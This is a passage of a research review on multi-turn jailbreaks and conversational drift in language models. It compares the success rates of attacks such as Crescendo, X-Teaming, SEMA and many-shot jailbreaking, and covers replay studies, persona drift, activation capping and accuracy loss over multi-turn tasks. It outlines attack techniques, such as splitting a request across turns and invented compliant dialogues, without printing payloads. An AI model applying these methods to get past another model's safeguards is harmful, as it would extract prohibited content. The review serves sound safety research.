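In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. They ran Crescendo, X-Teaming and three other attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows success rates against GPT-5. The first two columns use each attack's own judge, and the last counts an attack as successful only if three judges agree that it was.

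| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |

Across four target models, the smaller budget lowered X-Teaming's success rate by 16 to 31 percentage points and ActorBreaker's by 20 to 36, while Crescendo's changed by at most 5. Under the stricter judging, Foot-in-the-Door fell from first place to last. Much of the apparent difference between these attacks therefore came from the number of attempts allowed and the judge used.

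Zhang and colleagues also swapped components between attacks. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when they replaced its message-writing component with one from another attack. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance, although they can revise a message that fails. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading the responses may explain the better results. But the components also have different instructions, so the swaps changed more than the use of feedback.

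All five attacks are conversations, so comparing them with single prompts requires a different kind of matching. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives PAIR, the single-prompt search described earlier, up to five queries to match the five turns of its multi-turn attacks. Both attackers can then use roughly the same number of responses, but PAIR sends each attempt to the target without the earlier ones.

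*David vs. Goliath* (2026) instead trained two attackers with the same method, reinforcement learning. One could send a single message to another AI agent, and the other could use up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the single-message attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1% during training, and the multi-turn attacker's at 77.4%. The single-message attacker had a larger token budget but settled on prompts of about 70 tokens, so the token limit did not hold it back. The multi-turn attacker's small advantage could easily come from its two extra chances.

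### The same content in one turn or several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, sent disguised harmful requests to eight models, either whole or in pieces over several turns. They wrote the pieces in advance and didn't use the model's responses in either format, so the study tests the effect of splitting the text across turns without feedback. They labelled the results of 382 such tests by hand.

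Splitting the text of a request across several turns raised the average success rate slightly, from 21.0% to 24.1%. When the model had understood the request, the rate rose from 28.7% to 36.1%. However, weaker models sometimes lost track of the pieces. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the requests in one turn and only 16.7% in several.

Two methods with similar average success rates can succeed on very different requests. If each succeeds on 20% of requests, together they could cover anywhere from 20% to 40%. Of the requests that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successful requests worked only in a single turn, and none worked only over several.

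Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of these differences must be due to chance. If a request has a 50% chance of success in either format, then among requests that succeed at all, two-thirds will succeed in only one format. The lopsided split for Claude 3 Opus is better evidence, but 41.7% and 8.3% could be as few as five requests and one request out of twelve. If the format made no difference, six requests would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that chance could affect the size of the differences, but think it unlikely to explain them entirely, because for several models one format clearly succeeds more often. Running each request many times in both formats would show whether some requests really need several turns.

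### Conversations compressed into one prompt

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turned 537 successful conversations from the human red-teaming study by Li and colleagues into single prompts. Each prompt contained all the human's messages from a conversation, without the model's replies, in one of three fixed layouts. GPT-4o scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. For the original conversations, only the last response counted.

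| Model | Conversation | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.5 percentage points on GPT-4o compares the best of three prompts with one conversation, so the single-prompt side had three attempts. Individually, the prompt layouts did better than the conversation in six of twelve comparisons and worse in six, with an average gain of 1.8 points. The share of responses with the maximum harmfulness score was lower for the single prompt than for the conversation in ten of the twelve. A compressed prompt therefore produced some harmful content about as often as the conversation, but produced the most harmful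 responses less often.

For these models, then, the back-and-forth was mostly unnecessary once someone had found the right messages. But the red-teamers found those messages by talking with a model, so counting the compressed prompt as one attempt leaves out up to half an hour of human work per request. Ha and colleagues also found that some messages lost much of their effect in the single prompt, notably those that told the model to continue after a refusal. Such messages depend on the model's earlier replies, which the compressed prompt omits.

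The red-teamers had written their messages for versions of Llama 3 8B, so the multi-turn version was a fixed script on GPT-4o and Mistral 7B. The experiment therefore doesn't compare a prompt with live feedback either. Someone talking directly with GPT-4o might have done better than 71.5%.

### Feedback before the conversation

An attacker can also learn from the target's responses in advance and then send a single message without reading any replies. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* tested this with a small attacking model, Qwen3-4B. Its "online" methods train the attacker on the target's responses to the attacker's own messages. The paper's distinction between "online" and "offline" differs from the one between closed and open loops, because it classes an untrained attacker that reads earlier replies as "offline".

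On 574 jailbreaking targets, the untrained attacker's success rate averaged 3.8% across five models. Training raised it to 76.8% with one message. A version trained to send two messages averaged 35.0% and did worse than the one-message version on four of the five models. The most important feedback came during training, where it changed the attacker's weights. In this report's terms, this is adaptive prompt search with a learned search program, and it used a few thousand queries to the target.

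The poor result with two messages may be due more to how the attacker was trained than to the use of conversation. When both messages share one reward, the attacker has more difficulty learning which one helped. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, success fell as the number of generated turns rose from one to three while the number of passes through the training data stayed the same.

Two messages did better than one on all five models in a task where the target should remember a user's stated preferences, such as dietary restrictions. The averages were 19.3% for two messages and 14.6% for one. But if either response could count as a failure by the target, the attacker also had two chances, and two independent tries at 14.6% would give up to 27%. The gain is therefore not evidence that the attacker benefited from reading the first response before sending the second message.

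### Planned messages against live ones

*SEMA-Auto* comes closer to isolating feedback by comparing fixed scripts with live conversations. SEMA, an earlier attacker from several of the same developers, writes seven messages before the conversation begins and sends them all. SEMA-Auto reads each response before writing the next message and decides when to stop, with a limit of ten turns. Both attackers were trained by reinforcement learning against Llama 3.1 8B. Feng and colleagues mainly judged success by the last response in one conversation per request, which gave each attacker one chance. They also reported success at any turn. The table shows the results on HarmBench.

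| Target | SEMA, last response | SEMA-Auto, last response | SEMA, any response | SEMA-Auto, any response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.4% | 95.6% | 87.4% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.5% | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.4% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 74.8% |
| Average | 67.4% | 82.2% | 83.8% | 88.8% |

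If only the last response counts, SEMA-Auto, the live attacker, leads SEMA, the fixed script, by about 15 points on average. If a success on any turn counts, the lead shrinks to 5 points, because SEMA then gets credit for successes that it lost by continuing. The fixed script in the story example sometimes spoiled a good draft in the same way. Counting any success somewhat favours SEMA, which always has seven responses to judge, while SEMA-Auto stops after 3.7 turns on average.

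SEMA-Auto's lead is also smallest on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that both attackers had trained against. On AdvBench, where most of the requests were in both attackers' training data, the fixed script did slightly better on that model, 79.0% to 77.5%. On models that neither had trained against, SEMA-Auto led by up to 21 points on AdvBench and 23 on HarmBench. This fits the earlier point that feedback helps most when the controller has limited information about its system.

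The two attackers differ in more than feedback. SEMA started from Llama 3.1 8B and SEMA-Auto from Qwen2.5 7B, and different models scored their attempts during training. A version of SEMA-Auto built on Llama 3.2 3B averaged 74.7% on AdvBench, almost the same as SEMA's 74.5%, and scored about 5 points higher on HarmBench. That version is less than half the size of SEMA, so its results may understate the benefit of reading responses, but the choice of starting model clearly matters.

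Feng and colleagues then retrained both attackers directly against newer models. On GPT-6 Astra, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 61.0% of AdvBench requests and SEMA on 59.8%. On HarmBench, whose requests were new to both attackers, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 38.4% and SEMA on 26.4%. TRACE, another closed-loop attacker that they retrained against GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 4.2% of AdvBench requests and 3.8% of HarmBench requests. An attacker that follows a good script can therefore succeed far more often than one that uses feedback poorly.

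### Replaying a conversation

If an attacker needs feedback only to find the right messages, the same messages should work again when nobody is reading the responses. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, using successful conversations from X-Teaming and from TROJail, a trained multi-turn attacker. They resent the last message in a new conversation, then the last two, and so on up to the full list, with the target writing new responses each time. For each original conversation, they recorded the shortest replay that reached the original score.

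In 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming conversations, the shortest working replay contained 51% of the messages on average. For two-turn conversations, the average was 73% with X-Teaming and 68% with TROJail, so the last message alone was enough in more than half of them. In one five-turn example, the last message alone scored 4 out of 5, and the last two together scored 5. Wei and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier conversation is unnecessary once the attacker has the later messages, though the attacker may have needed it to discover them.

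Luck could produce similar averages, because the method takes the shortest replay that works and a five-turn conversation gets up to five chances. Suppose every replay had a 20% chance of success, regardless of length. Among five-turn conversations with at least one successful replay, the shortest successful replay would contain 2.56 messages on average, which is also 51% of the full length. For two-turn conversations, the same assumption gives 72%, close to X-Teaming's 73%. No replay would work for a third of the five-turn conversations, and the ratio is undefined for those. The averages therefore can't show how reliably a fixed script reproduces a success. Wei and colleagues note that repeating each replay would give a firmer estimate.

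A second experiment in the paper separates the effect of having more turns from the effect of keeping the earlier ones. Attacks that had failed after five turns got five more. With X-Teaming, continuing the full failed conversation raised the success rate by 8.8 points, averaged over six target models. Returning to the highest-scoring turn raised it by 10.5 points, and restarting from the shortest replayed history that matched that turn's score raised it by 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the final rates were 22.0%, 25.1% and 33.9%, respectively. The attacker could read the new responses in all three cases, so old messages in the transcript seem to have made the attacks less successful. Finding the shorter history required extra queries, but with X-Teaming the total number of queries was about the same because the attacks finished sooner.

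To isolate the effect of feedback, an experiment could run a live controller many times on each request, then send the controller's messages from each conversation, unchanged, to a fresh copy of the same model. The replay would have the same controller messages, number of turns and number of responses to judge, but the messages would not be adapted to the new responses. Failed conversations would have to be replayed too, because replaying only the successes would favour scripts that work well without feedback.

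Existing studies use parts of this design. Russinovich and colleagues replayed Crescendo's messages, but only the successful ones, and on models other than the ones originally attacked. Wei and colleagues replayed messages on the same model, but their main test also used only successful conversations, and they did not rerun the live attacker for comparison. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) simulates mental-health conversations in two modes. One follows a preset path and the other adapts to the replies, but the adaptive mode also adds a model that plans each round. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, saves its attack transcripts so that others can replay them against the original model or a different one.

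The story example illustrates what such an experiment would measure. The live controller succeeds with probability 0.92. It sends only the plain request in 20% of its conversations, then asks for a less formal draft in 50% and a more formal one in 30%. Replaying those messages to fresh copies of the model would put the final draft on target with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.35. If a hit on either draft counted as success, the probability would be about 0.51.

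But a replay understates how well a controller can do without feedback, since the best fixed script in that example reaches 0.45 and 0.65. Some of the replayed conversations ask for a more formal draft, which is the less useful correction to make without reading the first draft. The experiment would therefore also need a script designed to work without feedback, developed with as many practice queries as the live controller had, and a resampled single prompt with the same number of judged responses. In the story example, when either draft can count, the live controller's lead over the best script comes from reading the draft.

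## How earlier turns change later responses

A message can work better after other messages than on its own, even if nobody reads the model's replies in between. In the story example, the best fixed script does better than the best single prompt because its second message has a draft to correct. Earlier turns can also change the model's behaviour in ways the controller did not plan. These changes may move the model towards the target, or they may be a disturbance the controller has to correct.

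### Many examples in one prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the context without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it probably explains why worked examples helped so much in the formality experiment. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured how far such examples can override safety training.

Their prompts contained an invented dialogue, in which the assistant complied with requests that the target model would normally refuse, followed by the real request. The attacker sent all of this as one query, without reading any of the target's replies. On Claude 2.0, the method never worked with 5 invented exchanges and worked consistently with 256. The researchers set the number of exchanges, so its effect is causal. A single long prompt can therefore have the influence of a long dialogue.

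The effect also grew in a regular way. If P is the probability of a particular harmful response after n examples, then on average

−log P = C n⁻ᵃ + K,

where C, a and K are fitted constants. Suppose that K is 0 and a is 0.5. Using four times as many examples then halves −log P, so a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 rises to 1 in 100. Another fourfold increase brings it to 1 in 10. Safety training raised C but barely changed a, which means that it delayed the effect without removing it. In this example, four times as many examples would cancel out a doubling of C.

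Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form on ordinary tasks such as answering trivia questions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attack uses the same mechanism as harmless in-context learning. If so, training that mechanism away could make models worse at learning from examples. Adding a warning text before and after the prompt was much more effective than further training, and cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 examples.

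Both the questions and the answers in the examples were invented, so the main result doesn't separate the influence of the user's turns from the influence of the model's.

### The model's own replies

A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, so it may follow a transcript full of mistakes with another mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

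The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The higher that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Nothing else in the transcript changed, so this is evidence that the model's own earlier errors caused the lower accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, so transcript length also had an effect. The earlier errors affected larger models too, but not models that reason before answering.

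In more varied tasks, a model's earlier replies can help as well as hurt. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 2,973 completed conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They sent the same user messages again but replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged." Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

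This average combines much larger effects in both directions. On tasks with a pass-or-fail result, removing the model's own replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because later versions of a program build on earlier ones. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its own replies, while the other four models did better on average.

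Removing the replies also shortened the transcript, so the researchers repeated the test on 264 conversations, using filler as long as the original replies. The gain was 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short filler. The content of the replies therefore seems to matter more than their length.

They also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. Of 157 failed pass-or-fail conversations, 48.4% succeeded after at least one of these replacements. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, so each conversation had several chances to succeed by luck. When they ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time, even at a temperature of zero. Resending the conversations unedited would show how many of the successes were due to chance.

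Similar carry-over occurs in real conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a judge model to check 729 GPT-5.2 responses in conversations from a public collection. It flagged 14.3% of the responses as wrongly carrying over something from an earlier reply. In one case, a user received code for one method of analysing data and then asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting that belonged to the first method.

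Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 problems they retested disappeared. A new attempt might have avoided some of the errors anyway, so the comparison would be stronger if a second group had GPT-5.2 answer again with its original replies in place. In one response, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as though it had written it.

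A controller that repeatedly corrects a bad draft therefore leaves that draft in the context. This may be why the X-Teaming attacks described earlier worked better when they returned to a previous turn than when they continued a failed conversation.

### How a conversation changes internal representations

As a model reads a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has extracted from the text so far. Researchers can train a simple classifier on these numbers to tell, for instance, whether the model is processing a harmful or harmless response.

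*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* applies this method to five successful Crescendo conversations. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and the version protected by circuit breakers, keeping the final, prohibited response the same while varying how many preceding turns the model's context included. A classifier trained on single-turn exchanges then labelled each token of the response as harmful or harmless.

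The classifier tended to label fewer tokens as harmful when more of the conversation was included, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content consistently led it to label more tokens as harmful. Only the context changed, so the context caused the change in the activations. It is less certain that this change caused the model to comply, which the paper offers only as a possible explanation. The classifier may also have reacted to a difference between single-turn and multi-turn text that is unrelated to harm.

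In the experiment, hiding the model's earlier replies from the final response made that response look more harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others, which suggests that the user's messages were sometimes enough on their own. Putting the whole history into a single user message gave nearly identical activations, and the model generally still produced the prohibited content.

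This supports the transcript argument even when the controller can't reproduce the role markers, although the attacker still needs the model's half of the conversation. It may not hold for larger models, where G. and Lindsey found a greater difference between real and imitated transcripts.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a model represents true and false statements. They trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations for general yes-or-no questions. They also gave Gemma two conversations written elsewhere, as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model talks about its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma's answers were correct.

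| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The activations changed in a similar way. For questions about the conversation's topic, the classifier began to label false answers as true and true ones as false, while its labels for general facts mostly stayed the same. In a scripted argument between two models, the labels flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was adapting to a role and had not lost its knowledge.

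A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness produced much the same change as the inserted conversation, so the effect doesn't require a controller that reads the replies, or even replies that the model wrote. But the form of the text mattered. A science fiction story on a similar theme had a much weaker effect than a conversation in which the model appeared to have played the part. The researchers used only a few conversations and didn't test whether these particular activations caused the wrong answers.

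Effects like these could explain some of the success of multi-turn attacks, including DialTree's higher success rate at later turns. They could also make a fixed script more effective.

### Drift away from the assistant character

Chat training teaches a model to write as a helpful assistant by default, but the model can also write as many other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model is from this default. They recorded the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) as each played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. The assistant axis is the line from the average role's activations to the default assistant's. A model's position on it indicates how closely its current activations resemble the default assistant's.

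To test how this position changes, other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. None of the simulated users was trying to jailbreak the model.

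The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. This evidence is correlational, however. Messages in a therapy conversation resemble each other and respond to earlier turns, so the latest message also carries information about those turns. Sending it alone in a new conversation would show how much effect it has by itself.

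One case study suggests that the effect of an early message can fade. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its activations moved far from the assistant end. Several ordinary requests for explanations brought them back. Qwen had given unethical advice throughout, but it then refused the next harmful request in about half of the runs.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model far from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful responses. They assigned the model a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with the rate of harmful responses (0.39 to 0.52). The role could cause both the distance and the harmful responses, and distance alone predicts harm only roughly. The angel and demon roles put the model about equally far from the assistant end, but it gave more harmful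 responses as the demon.

Drift can also appear in long coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures it in 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding above that coding conversations stayed stable, because they studied much shorter conversations and judged stability by activations.

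Models can also drift from a character that the system prompt assigns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises a common hypothesis that the system prompt has less influence as the rest of the transcript grows.

### Whether drift grows or settles

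Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level rather than growing with each turn, which would inevitably take long conversations off course. They measured drift as Dₜ, the divergence between a model's next-token probabilities at turn t and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. Dₜ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while the user asked for increasingly incompatible changes over eight turns. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing in either task. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next,

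Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b Dₜ.

They interpret a negative slope b as a force pulling the model back towards an equilibrium at −a/b, where the expected change is zero. In some runs, they also inserted reminders of the original goal.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
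| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

A negative slope is weak evidence of such a force. If each Dₜ were an independent random draw around a fixed average μ, so that one turn had no influence on the next, the expected change would be μ − Dₜ, a line with a slope of −1. The 70B model's slopes are close to −1.

The fitted slope of b = −2.44 implies that the distance from equilibrium at each turn is 1 + b = −1.44 times the distance at the turn before, so the model would swing from one side to the other by growing amounts and never settle. This is probably an estimation error, since the line was fitted to only a few turns. The measurements do support the simpler claim that divergence did not build up over these short conversations, but they don't show what happens after a hundred turns.

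The experiments also don't separate the effects of the model's turns from those of the user's. In the rewriting task, the user kept asking for things that broke the original rules, so some of the measured drift was the model following those requests.

The evidence on reminders is causal because the researchers ran the same tasks with and without them. In the customer simulations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5. However, the estimated equilibrium did not always fall, and for the 70B model it rose slightly. The reminders came at fixed turns regardless of the model's replies, so this was open-loop correction, which can counteract some drift when the drift is predictable.

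### Correcting drift as it happens

Lu and colleagues built a correction that does respond to drift, which they call activation capping. Let h be the model's activations at some layer, v the assistant axis at that layer, and ⟨h, v⟩ the position of h along the axis. The software applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

At every token, the formula compares the position with the threshold τ. Only if the position is below τ does the formula change it, moving it back up to τ. This is a small feedback loop inside the model.

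Capping reduced harmful responses to a set of persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four standard tests. This shows that a model's position on the axis causally affects its responses. But these jailbreaks assigned a character at the start, so the figure doesn't measure protection against gradual drift.

The evidence on gradual drift consists of a few case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping switched on. In one original conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried. With capping, it gave more measured answers to the same messages and did not encourage the belief.

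Capping requires access to the model's activations, so someone using a chat window can correct drift only with messages. *ContextEcho* tests an exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted once after a long coding session. The exchange moved all 23 models back towards the usual assistant style, including those that had drifted little, which suggests that it resets the tone in general. Replacing the session with a summary did not reliably reset the tone.

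The same correction may not work throughout a conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed a model's activations in a fixed direction, the effect on its answers late in a conversation was sometimes the opposite of the effect early on. If the effect reversed, a controller that had tested its correction only at the start would make the error worse, and it could detect this only by checking the later responses.

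## Whether feedback helps in ordinary tasks

Most people who correct a model over several turns want working code, a right answer or text that suits them, which are requests that a model would not normally refuse. Continuing the conversation can still make the results worse, because old drafts and misunderstandings stay in the transcript. Whether people benefit overall depends on how much their corrections add to the first message.

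### One specification, all at once or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse language models perform when a user spreads a request over several turns. They took 600 instructions from standard tests and split each into short pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to collect 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages.

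Fifteen models received each task in three versions. The full version was the original instruction, the concatenated version listed all the pieces of that instruction in one message, and the gradual version revealed at most one piece per turn. Each model attempted each version of each task ten times. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Gradual |
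|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower for the gradual version than for the full one, but only about 5% lower for the concatenated version. Any information lost by splitting and rewording the instructions would have lowered the concatenated version's scores too, so the gap between the concatenated and gradual versions comes from the turns themselves, including the model's replies. This gap appeared even though the scoring favoured the gradual version. Laban and colleagues point out that a conversation got credit for its best answer on any turn, while a single message got only one answer.

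Whether spreading a request over several turns seems to help can depend on the baseline. In *SCB* (2026), a similar test of speech models, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% on the gradual version, which spreads the request over several turns. That was higher than its 70.0% on the full version but lower than its 81.6% on the concatenated one.

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into changes in aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on repeated runs of the same instruction. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, the gradual version lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71 and the 10th percentile from 70 to 20.

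These measures can make a loss of ability look like a loss of reliability, because four of the six tasks allow only scores of 0 and 100. A model that solves an instruction in two of ten runs has an aptitude of 100, the same as a model that solves it every time, so a drop from ten successes to two would count entirely as lost reliability. Still, the high aptitude scores show that models in conversation could solve many instructions in at least some runs, though not reliably.

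With the temperature set to zero, the gap between good and bad runs for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini was still about 30 points in conversation, compared with 3 and 7 points when the full instruction came in a single prompt. Commercial models are not perfectly deterministic even at that setting, and one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Models often gave a complete answer before they had all the requirements, filled the gaps with assumptions, and relied on that answer in later turns. Splitting an instruction into only two messages made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini much less reliable. But neither model did worse at translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time. They could translate each new sentence without changing the earlier part, but a new requirement can invalidate a whole program.

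### The limits of the simulated user

GPT-4o mini simulated the user in these conversations. It had the whole instruction and read each reply before choosing the next piece, for instance to answer a question from the model. The loop was closed, but the simulated user could vary only the order and wording of the pieces. It couldn't tell the model that an answer was wrong or an assumption was false.

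The simulated user also knew every requirement from the start, so it could have said everything in one message. The experiment therefore measures the harm from giving a known specification in pieces, but not the benefit of responding to faults in a draft.

### Newer models and changes of mind

The loss is somewhat smaller in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on recent models and found a drop of 33%, compared with 39% in the original test. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li and colleagues, whose experiment replaced a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", also found a smaller gap between the full and gradual versions in newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

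*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks and scored only the last reply. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 91.7% in one message to 55.4% over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. The database result may be partly due to the test, because five of the eight models, from Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in conversation. Such different models are unlikely to score so similarly unless something in the task or the scoring limited them all.

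Real users also change their minds, often because of what they see in a draft. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two user messages to the gradual version. In one example, a user buying 4 bags suggests buying 2 instead, then either confirms the change or goes back to 4.

| Extra messages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| Two clarifying questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
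| A proposed change, then accepted | 49.9% |
| A proposed change, then rejected | 47.4% |

The new errors often contained the rejected or outdated requirement. A rejected proposal also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when the whole exchange was written into a single message, so the discarded requirement causes part of the problem even without extra turns. Trying out ideas in a conversation can therefore make the model's answers less accurate, even when the user drops the ideas immediately.

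Further training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer at the end of a conversation as they would answer a single message with the final requirements, which raised average accuracy by 10.8 points. *Found in Conversation* similarly uses a model's own single-turn behaviour in training and concludes that this can largely close the gap caused by incomplete early instructions. These results support the view of Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that models fail mainly because they misjudge what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task.

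### Corrections that add information

*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how much corrections help. It gave 20 models 586 problems in reasoning, coding and a simulated household. For each problem, a model had up to five turns, in which it could run Python code, and two attempts at a final answer. In one condition, a simulated user said only whether an answer was wrong. In the other, GPT-4 also commented on the model's work.

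The success rate rose for all 20 models when they received comments, by between 1.7 and 17.2 percentage points. GPT-3.5, for example, improved from 36.2% to 51.4%. The number of turns and attempts was the same with and without comments, so the gains came from the comments. GPT-4 did slightly worse with its own comments (68.8%) than without them (69.5%), so the other models may have benefited mostly from a stronger model's advice.

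A model can give useful feedback on a task without being better at it. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct solved far fewer problems than GPT-3.5, yet its comments raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 3.2 points. Comments from a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window, the better problem solver of the two critics, lowered the rate by 10.4 points, so poor advice can be worse than only saying that an answer is wrong.

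*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models could improve with nearly ideal feedback. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and explained each mistake without revealing the final answer. The tested models, which included Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had up to ten attempts and could see all their earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

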